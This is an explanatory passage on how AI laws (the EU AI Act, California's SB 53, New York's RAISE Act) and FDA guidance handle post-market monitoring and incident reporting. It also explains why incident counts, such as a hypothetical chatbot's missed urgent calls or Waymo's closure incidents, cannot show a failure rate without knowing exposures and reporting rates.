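Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The provider must follow a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Under Article 26, deployers such as the invented clinic must monitor the system according to its instructions and notify the provider of serious incidents.

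Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The time limits are the same as during trials, except that a shorter limit of two days applies to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. While investigating, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The hypothetical provider should therefore save the phrase list and the logs before it corrects anything. If the chatbot is a medical device, most incidents fall under the separate reporting rules for such devices.

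The reporting duty applies only once the provider learns of an incident, so on its own it would give providers a reason not to look for incidents. Article 72 counters this by requiring providers to actively collect data, but the Act leaves the monitoring plan to specify how thoroughly they must search. A plan that relies on complaints would comply only under a generous reading of that requirement.

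California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. Both laws target catastrophic risks, such as a developer losing control of a model. A chatbot wrongly telling one caller to wait would not normally qualify, so these reports will provide very little evidence of how well ordinary safeguards work.

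The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved towards measuring how AI medical devices perform in use, but so far mostly by giving advice and asking questions. In January 2025 it published draft guidance encouraging manufacturers to include plans for monitoring performance after release. In September 2025 it asked the public which measures and data sources hospitals and manufacturers use to evaluate AI devices in practice, and what should trigger a closer look, but this request created no new duties. Such measurement is much needed because, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the great majority of cleared devices have no linked study that follows patients' outcomes.

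### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Even if every provider obeyed these laws, the number of incident reports would not show how often a system fails. Three unknown quantities produce each count:

reported incidents = exposures × failure rate × share of failures that someone notices and reports

Suppose the invented provider reports 12 missed urgent callers in a year. If it received 1,200 urgent calls, the miss rate could be 1% with every miss reported, or 10% with only one miss in ten reported. Even if every miss were reported, nobody could calculate the miss rate without knowing the number of urgent calls.

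Comparing two counts has the same weakness. At least 13 Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones in April and May 2026, and Waymo counted 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. We can't tell whether the June update made each encounter with a closure safer without knowing how many closures the cars met in each period, and the fleet had grown in between. A company may also report more incidents because it has started looking for them more carefully.

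Counts are still useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test, and one report can be enough to trigger a retest. Even without a denominator, counts can also refute an absolute claim. The 11 incidents show that the June update did not remove the risk, although they cannot show whether it halved the risk.
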